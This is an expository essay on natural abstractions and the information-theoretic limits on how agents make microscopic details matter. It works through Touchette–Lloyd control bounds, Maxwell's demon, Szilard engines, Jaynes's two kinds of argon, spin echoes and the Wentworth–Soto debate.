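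One defence of natural abstractions, which averages over all the agents there might have been, relies on this exact zero. But the zero depends on the agent's choice staying secret. If somebody has to write the summary before the agent picks a bit and announces which one, only one bit of news will arrive, but it could be about any of the 1,000 bits, so a sufficient summary must include them all.

Clever compression doesn't help much. A summary T leaves 1,000 − H(T) bits of uncertainty about the whole system. The uncertainties about the separate bits must add up to at least that much, so for a bit picked at random the average is at least

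1 − H(T)/1000.

On average, a 100-bit summary therefore misses at least 0.9 bits of what the announced flag shows. Once the agent chooses, the total and the chosen bit are enough again.

A farmer who can telephone the person beside the rock and ask about any atom is in the same position. Each call brings at most one bit, but no short summary of the rock could contain the answers to every call the farmer might make. The farmer may therefore receive only a few bits, even though a summary that could predict them would be very long.

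### A limit for any agent

The limit on the flag follows from a more general result. Suppose Y depends on X only through the ordinary summary S and the agent's measurement M. For someone who knows S, the chain X → M → Y is then a Markov chain, so the data-processing inequality applies with S known throughout:

I(X;Y | S) ≤ I(X;M | S) ≤ H(M | S) ≤ H(M).

The last two steps hold because a measurement can't give more information than the uncertainty about its result, and knowing S can't increase that uncertainty on average.

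If the measurement can affect the distant place only through the agent's action, H(A) also limits how much the agent can add. An agent with eight buttons can add at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits with each press, even if its instruments have recorded billions of bits. The actual amount can be far below the limit. The agent that picks a bit at random and keeps the number secret has measured 0.9993 bits beyond the total, but its flag adds none of them.

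For a real rock, even a generous limit leaves out nearly everything. Suppose an instrument could read one bit from each of ten billion atoms a second and send every result to the river. Reading each of the 3 × 10²⁵ atoms in a kilogram of quartz once would take

3 × 10²⁵ / 10¹⁰ = 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds,

or about 95 million years. After one year, the summary for the river would be about 3 × 10¹⁷ bits long, enormous compared with a rock's mass, shape and temperature, but it would cover only about one atom in a hundred million.

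The inequality limits how much an agent can add but not which details it adds. It also assumes that S includes everything that reaches the distant place without the agent. If the rock gave off a faint radio signal that S ignored, the river could depend on X in ways the agent's measurement didn't cover, and the limit wouldn't hold.

### Large effects from a few bits

If the raised flag were a crew's signal to open a dam, thousands of facts about the valley below would change, but all we could learn from them about the original system is that bit 17 was 1.

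In 2022, Wentworth proved a theorem about how much of an agent's influence survives at a distance, measured in bits of optimization. He explains the unit with a marble in a box with 16 slots. Someone tips and shakes the box so that the marble ends up in one of the four slots on the lower side. The number of possible slots has halved twice, so this is two bits of optimization.

The general definition compares two probability distributions for the same thing, one with the agent at work (P) and one for reference (Q):

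D(P‖Q) = Σ P(m) log₂[P(m)/Q(m)].

For the marble, P is 1/4 for each of four slots and Q is 1/16 for each of 16, so D is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Wentworth then considers the agent's direct output and a series of successively more distant layers. If the world outside the agent responds to a given output in the same way in both cases, D can't increase from one layer to the next. The proof, like that of the data-processing inequality, splits a joint quantity in two ways and drops a term that can't be negative.

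Suppose somebody always opens the sluice gate, while in the reference case it is open half the time. That is one bit of optimization at the gate. If noise makes the water level misleading one time in ten, the level indicates an open gate 90% of the time instead of 50%, which leaves 0.531 bits of optimization in the river.

This person's action carries no information about the rock to the river, because the gate is open whatever the atom does. A person who opens the gate only when the atom is on the left opens it half the time, the same as the reference. Judged by the gate alone, that person has done no optimization, but the gate's position gives one bit of information about the atom. Bits of optimization and bits of information about X are therefore different quantities, and a limit on one isn't automatically a limit on the other.

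A commenter tested the theorem on an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second. In an hour, a player can supply 36 million bits, so anything the player can reliably bring about must have had a chance of at least 1 in 2³⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of happening anyway. Another commenter replied that this assumes random key presses as the reference. If the reference is instead that nobody is at the keyboard, any sequence that includes a key press has probability zero, so D is infinite and the theorem sets no limit. Wentworth's proof works with any reference distribution, but the resulting number can mean very little unless there is a good reason to choose that distribution.

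Another commenter imagined sending a remote server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then changes every aspect of the world. By Wentworth's measure, this is a small amount of optimization, because random typing would have some chance of producing the same lines. Wentworth agreed, but added that the sender couldn't pick a specific goal for the system without supplying more bits.

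If the code is 200 characters long at 7 bits each, for example, the sender has at most 1,400 bits to choose among possible futures. That is enough to distinguish a huge number of futures, but far too little to specify the position of every atom in a gram of silicon. I think Wentworth's reply is right, but it covers only the sender's influence. If the superintelligence measures things for itself and acts on them, it creates its own channels, and the 1,400-bit limit doesn't apply to the details they carry.

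### What a measurement is worth to a controller

Another limit concerns agents that act on the system they have measured. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared two kinds of controller. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system, while a closed-loop controller measures it first. They judged both by how far they could reduce uncertainty about the system's state, from H(X) before the action to H(X′) afterwards. Their result is

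H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;A),

where ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any open-loop controller could achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of measurement therefore gives a controller at most one extra bit of order.

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a companion guide to the theorem, illustrates the difference with noise. Earplugs reduce the sound reaching the ear without measuring it. Noise-cancelling headphones measure the incoming sound and produce an inverted copy, so their state contains information about the source, and they can reduce the noise more than their padding alone would.

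The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper of 2004, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, is short. Suppose a closed-loop controller has measured the system and chosen action a. From then on, it is in the same position as an open-loop controller that always does a, except that it faces the narrower distribution P(X | a). It can't reduce that remaining uncertainty by more than ΔH_open. Averaging over the actions gives

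H(X′ | A) ≥ H(X | A) − ΔH_open.

Not knowing the action can't make someone less uncertain about X′ on average, so H(X′) is at least H(X′ | A). Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the result, because H(X) − H(X | A) is I(X;A).

Touchette and Lloyd's basic example is a single fair bit that the controller can flip or leave alone. Without a measurement, neither action makes the bit more predictable. A controller with a perfect sensor can flip every 1, so the bit always ends up as 0, which removes one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, so is the final bit, and uncertainty falls by 0.531 bits, exactly the amount of information the sensor supplied. The same inequality also gives a minimum amount of information needed to steer a chaotic system.

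This example also shows that an agent can use a detail without passing it on. With a perfect sensor, the final bit is always 0, so nobody can learn its original value from it. In the 1,000-bit model, an agent that knew the total could always flip just enough bits to make it 500 before it reached the distant place. People there would then learn nothing from the total, so an agent can shorten the summary as well as lengthen it. Similarly, a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees hides how cold the room would otherwise have been.

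The theorem gives a minimum for what an agent must have measured, but it is often a weak one. *Proof Explained*, a more detailed guide, describes a game in which a computer picks a random string of five bits and a player submits a guess. If the guess is right, the output is 00000, and otherwise it is the computer's own string. A player who knows the first four bits and always guesses that the last is 1 reduces the uncertainty from 5 bits to 2.83. An open-loop player could achieve a reduction of 1 bit from the most favourable starting distribution, so the theorem implies that this player has at least

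2.17 − 1 = 1.17 bits

of information about the string, though the real figure is 4. Watching the game from outside is enough to show that the player has seen something, but not how much. A player could also know all five bits and submit the opposite of each one. The guess would never be right, and the five bits would have achieved nothing.

The phrase "from any starting distribution" matters because a little knowledge can be extremely valuable. Wentworth once conjectured that observing n more bits would let an agent perform at most n more bits of optimization. He measured optimization by how much an outsider could learn about the agent's goal from the outcome. A password is a counterexample. Suppose a channel can transmit a million bits, but only if the sender includes the correct 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess gets through about once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, which averages about a billionth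 of a bit per attempt, while a sender who knows the password transmits all million bits.

This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because their open-loop term allows for the most favourable starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the same and a controller that takes no measurements happens to use it. It also doesn't contradict the limit on what an agent adds to the summary. If X is the password, the distant reader can learn at most 50 bits about X, while the million bits are about the sender's message.

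So a summary of the lock needs at most 50 extra bits, though those bits determine whether a million others get through. One commenter on the conjecture noted that it takes few bits to specify the catalyst for the Haber process, yet knowing it lets people make a great deal of food and explosives. Another replied that this is knowledge of a law of nature, which applies in many places, rather than a measurement of one system's state. That distinction seems fair, but the example also shows why the number of bits doesn't measure their importance.

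### The future colour of the Sun

In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch makes a much larger claim about the effects of knowledge. According to the theory of stellar evolution, he writes, the Sun will shine steadily for about another five billion years and then swell to about a hundred times its present diameter, which would destroy the Earth. If people or their successors are still here, they may want to prevent this, and no known law of physics rules that out. Broadly, they would have to remove matter from the Sun.

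Deutsch concludes that nobody can predict the colour of the Sun ten billion years from now without taking a position on the future of knowledge. In his view the colour depends on politics, wars and how people treat their children, but not on the geology of Venus or the craters on the Moon. Size, mass and energy are therefore poor guides to what matters in the long run.

He is sure it is a mistake to think that humanity will probably destroy itself first or never develop the necessary technology. In any case, that pessimism is a theory about human affairs and doesn't follow from physics, so anyone who relies on it to predict the Sun's colour has already accepted that human affairs are relevant. He also extends the argument to other stars, since the proportions of different colours in the galaxy depend on whether intelligent life has altered many stars. The observations when he wrote were consistent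 with no life beyond the solar system.

The argument is convincing as a claim about what could matter, provided that controlling a star is possible. Nobody has come close to doing it, so there is no direct evidence that it is. Even if it is possible, a summary of the Earth for a distant astronomer need not be long. If the astronomer could distinguish 1,000 states of the Sun, seeing one of them would reveal at most log₂ 1000, or about 10, bits about the Earth. Many wars and childhoods might have affected the Sun's state, as each of 100 coins affects whether the number of heads is odd, but that state would reveal little about any one of them.

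The contrast with the Moon's craters also depends on what people choose to do. Deutsch is right that the craters don't affect the Sun's fate by themselves, but like the atom in the rock, they could do so through an agent's policy. If a future society decided whether to save the Sun by checking whether one crater was wider than another, the astronomer's summary would have to include the craters.

### Several agents and repeated actions

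The 1,000-bit model has one agent that acts once. With several agents, we can't find the total by adding up what each contributes alone. Two agents that both show bit 17 add one bit between them, not two. On the other hand, if one agent shows a secretly chosen bit and another shows only its number, each adds nothing alone and the pair adds 0.9993 bits. The general limit still holds if M stands for all the agents' measurements together:

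I(X;M₁,M₂ | S) = I(X;M₁ | S) + I(X;M₂ | S,M₁).

The last term counts only what the second measurement adds for someone who already has the first.

Repeated action by one agent works the same way. An agent that reads bit 17 every hour adds nothing after the first reading if the bit doesn't change, but one that reads a new bit every hour would reveal the whole system in 1,000 hours. Touchette and Lloyd's basic theorem covers a single action, and they extend it by counting only the new information a controller gains at each step, given everything it did before. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports a similar result for physical entropy under repeated feedback. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) develops a related approach for chaotic systems with many variables and uses it to reduce drag in a turbulent flow along a wall.

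Agents that respond to one another can make far more details relevant than they transmit. Suppose ten agents act in turn, and each uses the earlier flags to decide which bit to read. One agent starts with a fixed bit. The next reads one of two bits, depending on the flag it sees, the one after that reads one of four, and the tenth reads one of 512. That makes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

possible readings, more than the system has bits. Any bit in the system might therefore affect some flag, although the ten flags together can carry at most ten bits. Those ten flag positions and the total still make a short sufficient summary, but to work it out from the system, somebody would have to know every agent's rule.

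Agents may also choose their policies according to what they expect others to do. The person beside the rock might report the atom honestly to a farmer who pays, but let a coin toss decide the report for one who doesn't. A farmer who knows which kind of report he is getting can learn one bit about the atom from an honest report and nothing from a coin toss. The model gives the number of bits once the policies are fixed, but it doesn't predict which policies the agents will settle on.

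## Testing the argument on a gas and an experimenter

The standard example of an abstraction is summarizing a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature. In 2024 Martín Soto, an alignment researcher, questioned this example in a conversation with Wentworth. Soto suggested that pressure is useful to people because they care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it.

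Wentworth disagreed. He argued that pressure, volume and temperature are still the right summary of the gas now if this person wants to predict where the particle will be later. They contain nearly everything about the earlier state that affects the later one, which includes the particle's position, as long as the two moments aren't too close together. He made an exception for very fine details, such as the tenth binary digit of the position. No data would improve on a blind guess about that digit, so the person needs no summary to predict it.

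Soto replied that tracking the pressure wouldn't help, because it gives no information about where the particle is. Wentworth answered that people can't freely pick what to track, because their observations limit them. Chaos makes one particle's later position unpredictable without extremely precise observations, and anyone who lacks those can do no better than track pressure, volume and temperature.

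### One molecule in a box of air

We can test both answers on a 10-centimetre-wide box of still air in which somebody has just seen a marked molecule at the left-hand wall. The molecule collides about seven billion times a second and travels about 200 times its own diameter between collisions. If we treat the molecules as billiard balls, each collision multiplies an error in the molecule's direction by about 200. Nine collisions turn an error of 10⁻²⁰ radians into several radians, so nobody can follow the exact path for much more than a nanosecond.

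The molecule's rough location is predictable for much longer, because it drifts across the box only by diffusion. With a diffusion coefficient D of 2 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second, the sighting goes out of date with a time constant of

L²/(π²D) = 0.01/(9.87 × 0.00002) ≈ 51 seconds.

After about half a minute, the chance that the molecule is in the left half is close to 0.5 + 0.637 × e^(−t/51), with t in seconds. That is 70% after one minute and 50.2% after five.

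After five minutes, Wentworth is right that the earlier sighting adds almost nothing to the usual three numbers, which are a sufficient summary. Soto is also right, because those numbers leave a full bit of uncertainty about which half of the box the molecule is in. Someone who knew only the dimensions of the box could guess the half just as well, so a summary can be sufficient for a question even when it contains no information about the answer.

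Suppose that one second after the sighting, the observer slides a partition across the middle of the box. The molecule has typically drifted only about 6 millimetres by then, so it is almost certainly still on the left, and it stays there as long as the partition is in place. A day later, the sighting still predicts which half the molecule is in, while pressure, volume and temperature don't. Wentworth's argument from chaos no longer applies, because the partition preserves information that would otherwise have been lost within minutes.

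### Maxwell's demon and the one-molecule engine

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being, now called Maxwell's demon, that operates a shutter between two halves of a box of gas. The demon can let fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, which makes one half hot and the other cold. Or it can let molecules pass only to the left until all the gas is in the left half. Either result could drive an engine, apparently without the demon doing any work. The second law of thermodynamics seems to forbid this. In one common version of the law, no machine that works in cycles can take heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn all of it into work.

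Robertson and Prunkl (2023) explain in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?* that Maxwell thought only clumsiness, and no physical principle, prevented people from doing what the demon does. If so, the second law would be a fact about human abilities as much as about gases.

Leo Szilard reduced the demon's work to a single choice in 1929. His engine is a box that contains one molecule, with surroundings at a steady temperature T. *Information flow and entropy production on Bayesian networks* (2015) describes the steps:

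1. The molecule bounces around and is equally likely to be anywhere in the box.
2. The demon slides a partition into the middle.
3. The demon checks which side the molecule is on, and gains one bit.
4. The demon lets the molecule push the partition slowly to the far end, while heat from the surroundings keeps the molecule at temperature T.

The moving partition can lift a weight. One molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. As the molecule's space grows from V/2 to V, the work is

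W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

at 300 kelvin. This would lift a bacterium with a mass of a trillionth of a gram by about 0.3 micrometres.

If the demon's reading is wrong one time in ten, it can't safely let the partition go all the way, because on the wrong occasions it would have to squeeze the molecule into no space at all. It does best to stop when the side where it expects the molecule fills 90% of the box. The average work, in units of kT, is then

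0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

This is ln 2 times 0.531, the number of bits of information in a reading that is wrong one time in ten. An operator who made the same moves based on a coin toss instead of the reading would lose about 0.51 kT per cycle on average.

The demon can attach the weight so that it rises by the same amount whichever side the molecule was on. Unlike the river below the sluice gate, the weight then carries no information about the detail that the agent used. By the definition in the first section, the ordinary summary of the gas is still sufficient for predicting the weight, provided the predictor knows that the demon is there. With the same gas but no demon, the weight wouldn't move. So the ordinary description leaves out the agent, and adding the molecule's position wouldn't make up for that.

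### Clearing the demon's memory

After one cycle the molecule could again be anywhere, and the only record of where it was is in the demon's memory. A demon with unlimited blank memory could keep lifting weights and storing random bits, but it would have to erase those bits to return to its starting state.

Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least k ln 2. Entropy here means k times the natural logarithm of the number of microscopic states that fit the large-scale description, so two equally likely states contribute k ln 2. The erasure therefore releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. Suppose the memory is another one-molecule box, in which left stands for 0 and right for 1. To reset it to 0 without first looking at it, the demon pushes a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half. That takes at least kT ln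 2 of work, which cancels the gain. A demon that misreads the molecule one time in ten needs the same minimum work to erase its record, since the record is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but it gains less work from the molecule and so ends up with a loss.

Robertson and Prunkl report that many physicists fully accept Landauer's principle, while some philosophers of physics, notably John Norton, reject it. Earman and Norton objected that some of the proofs rely on particular mechanisms and don't establish the principle in general. Myrvold's *Two Sciences Called "Thermodynamics"* (2023) treats the principle as a consequence of the second law. If so, the principle can't be independent evidence that the demon fails to violate that law.

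The better evidence is that people can now manipulate single molecules and still haven't built an engine that beats the usual limits. Robertson and Prunkl point out that such an engine would solve the energy crisis, and that physicists would be rushing to work on it if they thought it possible. So Maxwell was probably wrong that only our clumsiness keeps us from breaking the second law. But an agent can still get work from a detail that the ordinary summary leaves out, as long as using its memory raises entropy elsewhere.

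### A particle on an electric staircase

In *Information heat engine*, Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) built a demon of this kind from a microscope, a camera and a computer. They fixed a particle made of plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass surface at a single point, so that it could only rotate. Water molecules kept knocking it one way or the other. Electric fields made some angles more stable than others and added a slight overall slope, so turning the particle in one direction was like climbing a spiral staircase. Left alone, the particle sometimes jumped up a step but more often jumped down.

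Every 44 milliseconds, the computer checked the particle's angle. If the particle had moved into a chosen region, the computer switched the field so that the high and low points changed places, and the particle usually settled one step further up. Otherwise it did nothing. The researchers had chosen the region so that each switch lowered the particle's energy. The energy for the climb therefore came from random collisions with water molecules rather than from the field.

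With the shortest delay between check and switch, 1.1 milliseconds, the particle was in the chosen region 5.9% of the time. In natural units, where one bit equals ln 2, each check gave

I = −0.059 ln 0.059 − 0.941 ln 0.941 = 0.22,

or about 0.32 bits. The average gain can't exceed kT × I, so the limit was 0.22 kT per cycle. The particle gained 0.062 kT, which is 28% of the limit.

At 300 kelvin, that gain is about 2.6 × 10⁻²² joules per cycle, or 6 × 10⁻²¹ watts. A 100-watt computer uses more than 10²² times as much power. Toyabe and colleagues note that the second law holds once the calculation includes the energy the demon uses.

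With a longer delay, the particle climbed more slowly, and when the delay was long enough, it went down the stairs. It needed only about 10 milliseconds to settle near a low point, so a late switch acted on a position that the particle had already left. The sighting of the molecule in the box of air also went out of date, but over minutes. Which details an agent can use therefore depends partly on how quickly it can respond.

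Later experimenters have used similar feedback to cool nanoparticles to thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, according to *Performance limits of information engines* (2024).

### Two kinds of argon

An experimenter can also exploit a fine difference in a gas without looking at individual molecules. In *The Gibbs Paradox*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1992) imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which behave identically in every experiment anyone can do today. A2 dissolves in a rare element called Whifnium and A1 doesn't, but nobody has discovered Whifnium yet.

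Suppose a barrier in a box separates half a mole of A1 from half a mole of A2, both at the same temperature and pressure. Somebody removes the barrier and the gases mix. Today's chemist sees no change and records no change in entropy, and all the chemist's predictions about argon are correct.

In the next century, somebody makes a piston out of Whifnium. A2 passes straight through it, so only A1 pushes on it. As A1 slowly expands from half the box to the whole box, the work is

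0.5 × 8.314 × 300 × ln 2 ≈ 864 joules,

where 8.314 is the gas constant R, in joules per mole per kelvin. A second piston, of an element called Whafnium that lets only A1 through, gets another 864 joules from A2. The total is about 1.7 kilojoules, enough to lift a kilogram about 176 metres. All of this energy comes from the surroundings as heat, and the argon has the same temperature, pressure and energy at the end as at the start.

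Someone who has the pistons must therefore say that ordinary mixing raises the entropy, by R ln 2 = 5.76 joules per kelvin for one mole of gas in total. Multiplying this by 300 kelvin gives the 1.7 kilojoules of work that uncontrolled mixing wastes. As Jaynes points out, every atom might follow exactly the same path before and after the discovery of Whifnium, which changes only what the experimenter can do.

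The work also equals kT ln 2 for each of the 6.02 × 10²³ atoms in a mole. A Maxwell's demon sorting the mixed gas would have to learn one bit about every atom. The pistons need no measurements because the argon started out sorted. They can sort it again only if somebody puts the 1.7 kilojoules back. The new summary is hardly longer than the old one, because it only has to add the amount of each kind on each side.

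Someone who has never heard of Whifnium could see the pistons turn heat completely into work while the argon apparently stays the same, which would look like a violation of the second law. The owner of the pistons could be fooled in the same way if A2 were itself a mixture of two kinds, and so on without end. Jaynes concludes that the second law covers only what experimenters can reliably do with the variables they have chosen. An experimenter who sees an apparent violation should look for a missing variable before announcing a violation.

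Jaynes says the discovery of isotopes came very close to making his story real. But his pistons work only because the two kinds of atom differ permanently. If all the atoms are the same kind, nothing about an atom shows which side it came from, so no piston could separate them again. To separate them, somebody would have to follow every atom's path. Even if the series of new pistons is endless in principle, it doesn't make every microscopic detail available.

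### An echo from scattered spins

In 1950 Erwin Hahn found a way to restore order that seemed to have disappeared. The nuclei of hydrogen atoms in a liquid behave like tiny magnets. In a strong magnetic field, a radio pulse can make them all point sideways in the same direction. They then rotate together and produce a signal. The field is never perfectly even, so some nuclei rotate faster than others, and they spread out like runners on a circular track until the signal vanishes. After a second pulse, the signal returns without further intervention.

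The process is easiest to follow in a version that Herman Carr and Edward Purcell published in 1954. A nucleus that gains δ radians per second on the average is δτ ahead after a time τ. The second pulse flips all the nuclei over, which changes this lead to −δτ. After another interval τ, the nucleus has gained δτ again, so

−δτ + δτ = 0.

This is true for every δ, so fast and slow nuclei line up again at the same moment.

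Suppose the rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 turns per second. After 10 milliseconds the angles have a standard deviation of one full turn, or 6.28 radians, and the signal has fallen to

e^(−6.28²/2) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹

of its original strength. If the second pulse comes then, the signal is back 10 milliseconds later, apart from some losses.

Just before the second pulse, the total magnetisation is practically zero, as it would be if the nuclei pointed in truly random directions. But the pulse produces an echo only if the nuclei were once aligned, so the magnetisation alone isn't enough to predict what comes next. If we also know that a first pulse aligned the nuclei, and when, we can predict the echo without knowing the angle of any particular nucleus.

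Waugh, Rhim and Pines compare two demons in *Spin Echoes and Loschmidt's Paradox*. Maxwell's demon has to look at individual molecules, but it can work on any gas, whatever its history. Loschmidt's demon is named after Josef Loschmidt, who pointed out in the 1870s that a gas would retrace its expansion if every molecule's velocity reversed. This demon uses only large-scale manipulations and needs to know only the laws that govern the system, but it can only return the system to an earlier state. Hahn's pulse belongs to this second type. It makes a hidden detail matter on a large scale, but it doesn't produce an agent-created channel in the sense of the first section, because nobody measures anything.

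In *More on the demons of thermodynamics*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Jeener (2023) objects to treating Hahn's experiment as a realisation of Loschmidt's reversal. Hahn explained the echo by the ordinary behaviour of spins that don't affect one another, with no violation of the second law. The objection is fair, because the liquid never lost its order. Each nucleus's angle still depended on the field strength at its location, but this relationship didn't show up in the total magnetisation.

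However, the echo doesn't require the spins to be independent. Waugh and colleagues describe echoes in solids whose nuclei interact. They also report a thought experiment by Hahn in which a strong magnetic field reverses the direction of every particle in a flat gas of identical charged particles, without anyone knowing where the particles are. They leave open whether every isolated system can be reversed in a similar way.

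Nobody knows how to do it for a box of ordinary air. Even in Hahn's liquid the order doesn't last, because the nuclei move around and their surroundings disturb them. If these disturbances have a time constant of 100 milliseconds, an echo after 20 milliseconds keeps 82% of its strength, and one after 400 milliseconds keeps only about 2%.

### Dependence on means and dependence on opinion

Jaynes argued from cases like the argon that entropy measures the size of the class of microscopic states that fit an experimenter's chosen variables. Two experimenters can therefore assign different entropies to a gas in the same microscopic state, and both can be right. He called entropy "anthropomorphic", but he didn't think this made it unreal. He compared it to the number of fish someone catches, which is an objective fact even though it depends on how much that person knows about fish.

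Myrvold recounts that critics of such views ask how anybody's ignorance could affect a gas. Karl Popper ridiculed the idea that molecules escape from a bottle because we don't know all about them, and David Albert asked how our ignorance could make milk dissolve in coffee. Myrvold answers that nobody has ever claimed ignorance does these things. Milk spreads through coffee because of how the molecules move. The entropy that depends on an experimenter is a different quantity, which measures how much work someone could get out of a system.

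Myrvold (2020), in *The Science of ΘΔᶜˢ* (his abbreviation for "thermo-dynamics"), makes this second quantity precise. Take a set M of available manipulations that lead from state a to state b. For each one, divide every amount of heat Q that enters the system by the temperature T of its source, and add up the results. The entropy difference is the smallest number that none of these sums exceeds:

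S_M(a → b) = least upper bound of Σ Qᵢ/Tᵢ over the manipulations in M.

Adding the Whifnium and Whafnium pistons to M changes the answer for argon from zero to R ln 2. People may choose which manipulations to consider, but, as Myrvold says, "nature chooses the response". People needn't carry out the manipulations themselves. In a climate model, a volcano's emissions can play the same role as an experimenter moving a piston.

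His examples also show that someone can see a difference without being able to use it. Two gases of different colours have no entropy of mixing for someone whose equipment can't act differently on the two colours. The particles in a can of paint may all contain different numbers of atoms, but sliding a partition into the can doesn't lower the paint's entropy, because no available tool responds to such tiny differences.

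Myrvold also discusses a question that he credits to the physicist Shelly Goldstein. If an angel tells you the exact state of a system without touching it, has the system's entropy gone down? On the means-relative view, the answer depends on what you can do with the information. Someone who learns which side of Szilard's box the molecule is on can use that to extract kT ln 2 of work, but only if they have a movable partition.

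Robertson and Prunkl accept that entropy depends on an agent's means but deny that this makes it subjective. In their version of the mixing problem, Alice can separate two gases and Bob can't, so when the gases mix, only Alice loses the chance to do some work. They compare this with special relativity, in which the time between two events depends on the observer's motion, but everybody agrees on the time once the motion is specified. In the same way, everybody can agree on the entropy relative to Alice's equipment. Such quantities are less fundamental than ones that are the same for everyone, but they are just as objective.

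This seems right. If Bob sincerely believed that his ordinary steel piston was made of Whifnium, he would still get no work from mixing argon, because the weight he can lift depends on his equipment and not on what he believes about it.

Not everyone accepts the details. Myrvold's version leaves out the principle that an isolated system settles into equilibrium by itself. *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (2022) argues that it is, and that Myrvold's approach makes it seem otherwise only by removing something fundamental from its axioms. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, think the choice between objective and subjective is too crude. They also deny that objective quantum probabilities can settle the matter, an idea Robertson and Prunkl use in part of their argument. Rubino, Brukner and Manzano (2026), in *Coarse-Grained Quantum Thermodynamics*,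 find that instruments of limited precision often lead to different conclusions from finer ones, though their subtitle calls the laws themselves "observation-independent".

For abstractions, the means-relative view supports the given-agents claim from the first section. Once somebody lists the pistons, pulses and demons that exist, physics determines which variables matter for a gas, and an outsider could work them out. The agent-free claim fails for the complete list of useful variables, since a new piston can add one. It still has some support, because air spreads through a box and settles to a steady pressure whether or not anyone is there.

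The comparison with relativity doesn't help as much with the convergence claim. An observer who knows the rules of relativity can calculate the time any other observer would measure. Bob can do something similar for Alice only if he knows about her pistons, and he couldn't discover that there are two kinds of argon through any experiment with his own equipment.

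## Judging whether one set of abstractions still serves every agent

Wentworth's answer to someone like Bob, who can't discover the two kinds of argon, starts from the physics Bob and Alice share. A commenter asked him whether a researcher who builds both a simulated world and the mind that perceives it might find only his own ideas there. Wentworth replied that most of his results don't involve an observer. He called information at a distance more a property of the universe than of the observer, and compared it to the conservation of energy. Somebody has to write the equation, but energy stays constant even in places nobody will ever see. If aliens did physics in a radically different way, he would expect their theories either to be equivalent to ours or to make wrong predictions.

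In 2025 he said much the same about the usual summary of a gas. He thinks it contains everything that a human, an alien or a superintelligence could use to predict the gas's state a short time later. On AXRP he extends this to agents, who in his view can affect distant things only through such summaries.

The limits from earlier sections resemble the conservation of energy in that no agent can change them. Influence is local, processing never adds information about the source, and chaos uses up precision at a fixed rate, whoever is acting. But people can add to the facts that get through within those limits. Anyone with a microscope and a sluice gate can make a microscopic fact about a rock affect the river by setting the gate according to what they see.

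The claim about agents has a similar gap. Someone who uses existing channels needs only the information those channels carry, but someone who builds a new one has to know which atom to look at, how to see it and how to connect the microscope to the gate, none of which was in the old summary. If agents might build any channel, the 1,000-bit model suggests that no detail can safely be left out. In practice, the list of necessary details stays short because microscopes and motors cost money and people build few channels to single atoms, so its length depends on what people do as well as on physics.

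Another commenter tried to define good abstractions without mentioning agents, as the parts of the world that have surprisingly large effects. Pressure would qualify, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of the point in America with half the population on each side would not. Soto thought this definition was circular, since how large an effect is depends on which things somebody has decided to count. He added that counting more things wouldn't help, because one can always construct as many things that depend on one fact as on another.

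Two atoms that can each be on the left or the right illustrate Soto's point. They have four equally likely arrangements, which can be divided into two pairs in three ways: by the first atom's position, by the second's, or by whether the atoms are on the same side. Knowing which pair an arrangement belongs to in one division doesn't help predict its pair in either of the others. Soto is right that counting gives no reason to prefer any of the three, but physics does, because an instrument can read either of the first two in one place, while the third requires looking in two places and comparing.

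### Sensors, goals and a board of 36 squares

Soto's own account starts from the distinctions an observer can make. Pressure, volume and temperature are a natural summary for people because they preserve nearly everything that human senses and ordinary instruments can detect and that still matters later. An observer with other senses would start from other distinctions and might reach a different summary. No observer could track something its senses gave no clue to. When Soto asked Wentworth if he disagreed with this account, Wentworth said it sounded right.

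This concession means that "natural" can't mean "the same for every possible observer", and that any convergence has to come from something that leads real observers to the same abstractions.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that the pressure toward shared abstractions comes almost entirely from similarities between the observers, and it considers what happens as each similarity is removed. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue. A Sentinel Islander who has never seen a laptop won't have a concept of one. A system with unlimited memory may not need abstractions at all, and systems with different goals will find different ones useful.

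The essay illustrates the last two with a game on a board of 6 by 6 squares, each black or white. A player moves a cursor and can change the colour of the square under it. One player, A, scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. A could learn a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares if nothing penalises long programs, but will probably learn just two categories, top and bottom, if memory is limited.

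A second player, B, has the same senses and memory but scores for white squares on the outer rim and black squares in the inner 4 by 4 block. B will probably learn "rim" and "middle". The top and bottom halves each have 18 squares, 8 of them in the middle block, so knowing which half a square is in gives 0 bits of information about whether it is in the middle. Although the players differ only in their goals, each player's summary is useless to the other.

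The essay argues that if the hypothesis applies only to systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it is close to the claim that identical systems have identical abstractions. The essay includes an offer to describe, for any abstraction, a system that would lack it.

Of the four conditions, Wentworth fully accepted only that systems need mostly the same environment. He thought capable systems could overcome differences in senses, as people did when they learned to use infrared and radio waves. He also expected systems to converge despite different goals and constraints, and said that a failure to do so would be one of the clearest ways to refute him. His one proviso was that the goals and the environment must reward general-purpose abilities and the system must acquire them.

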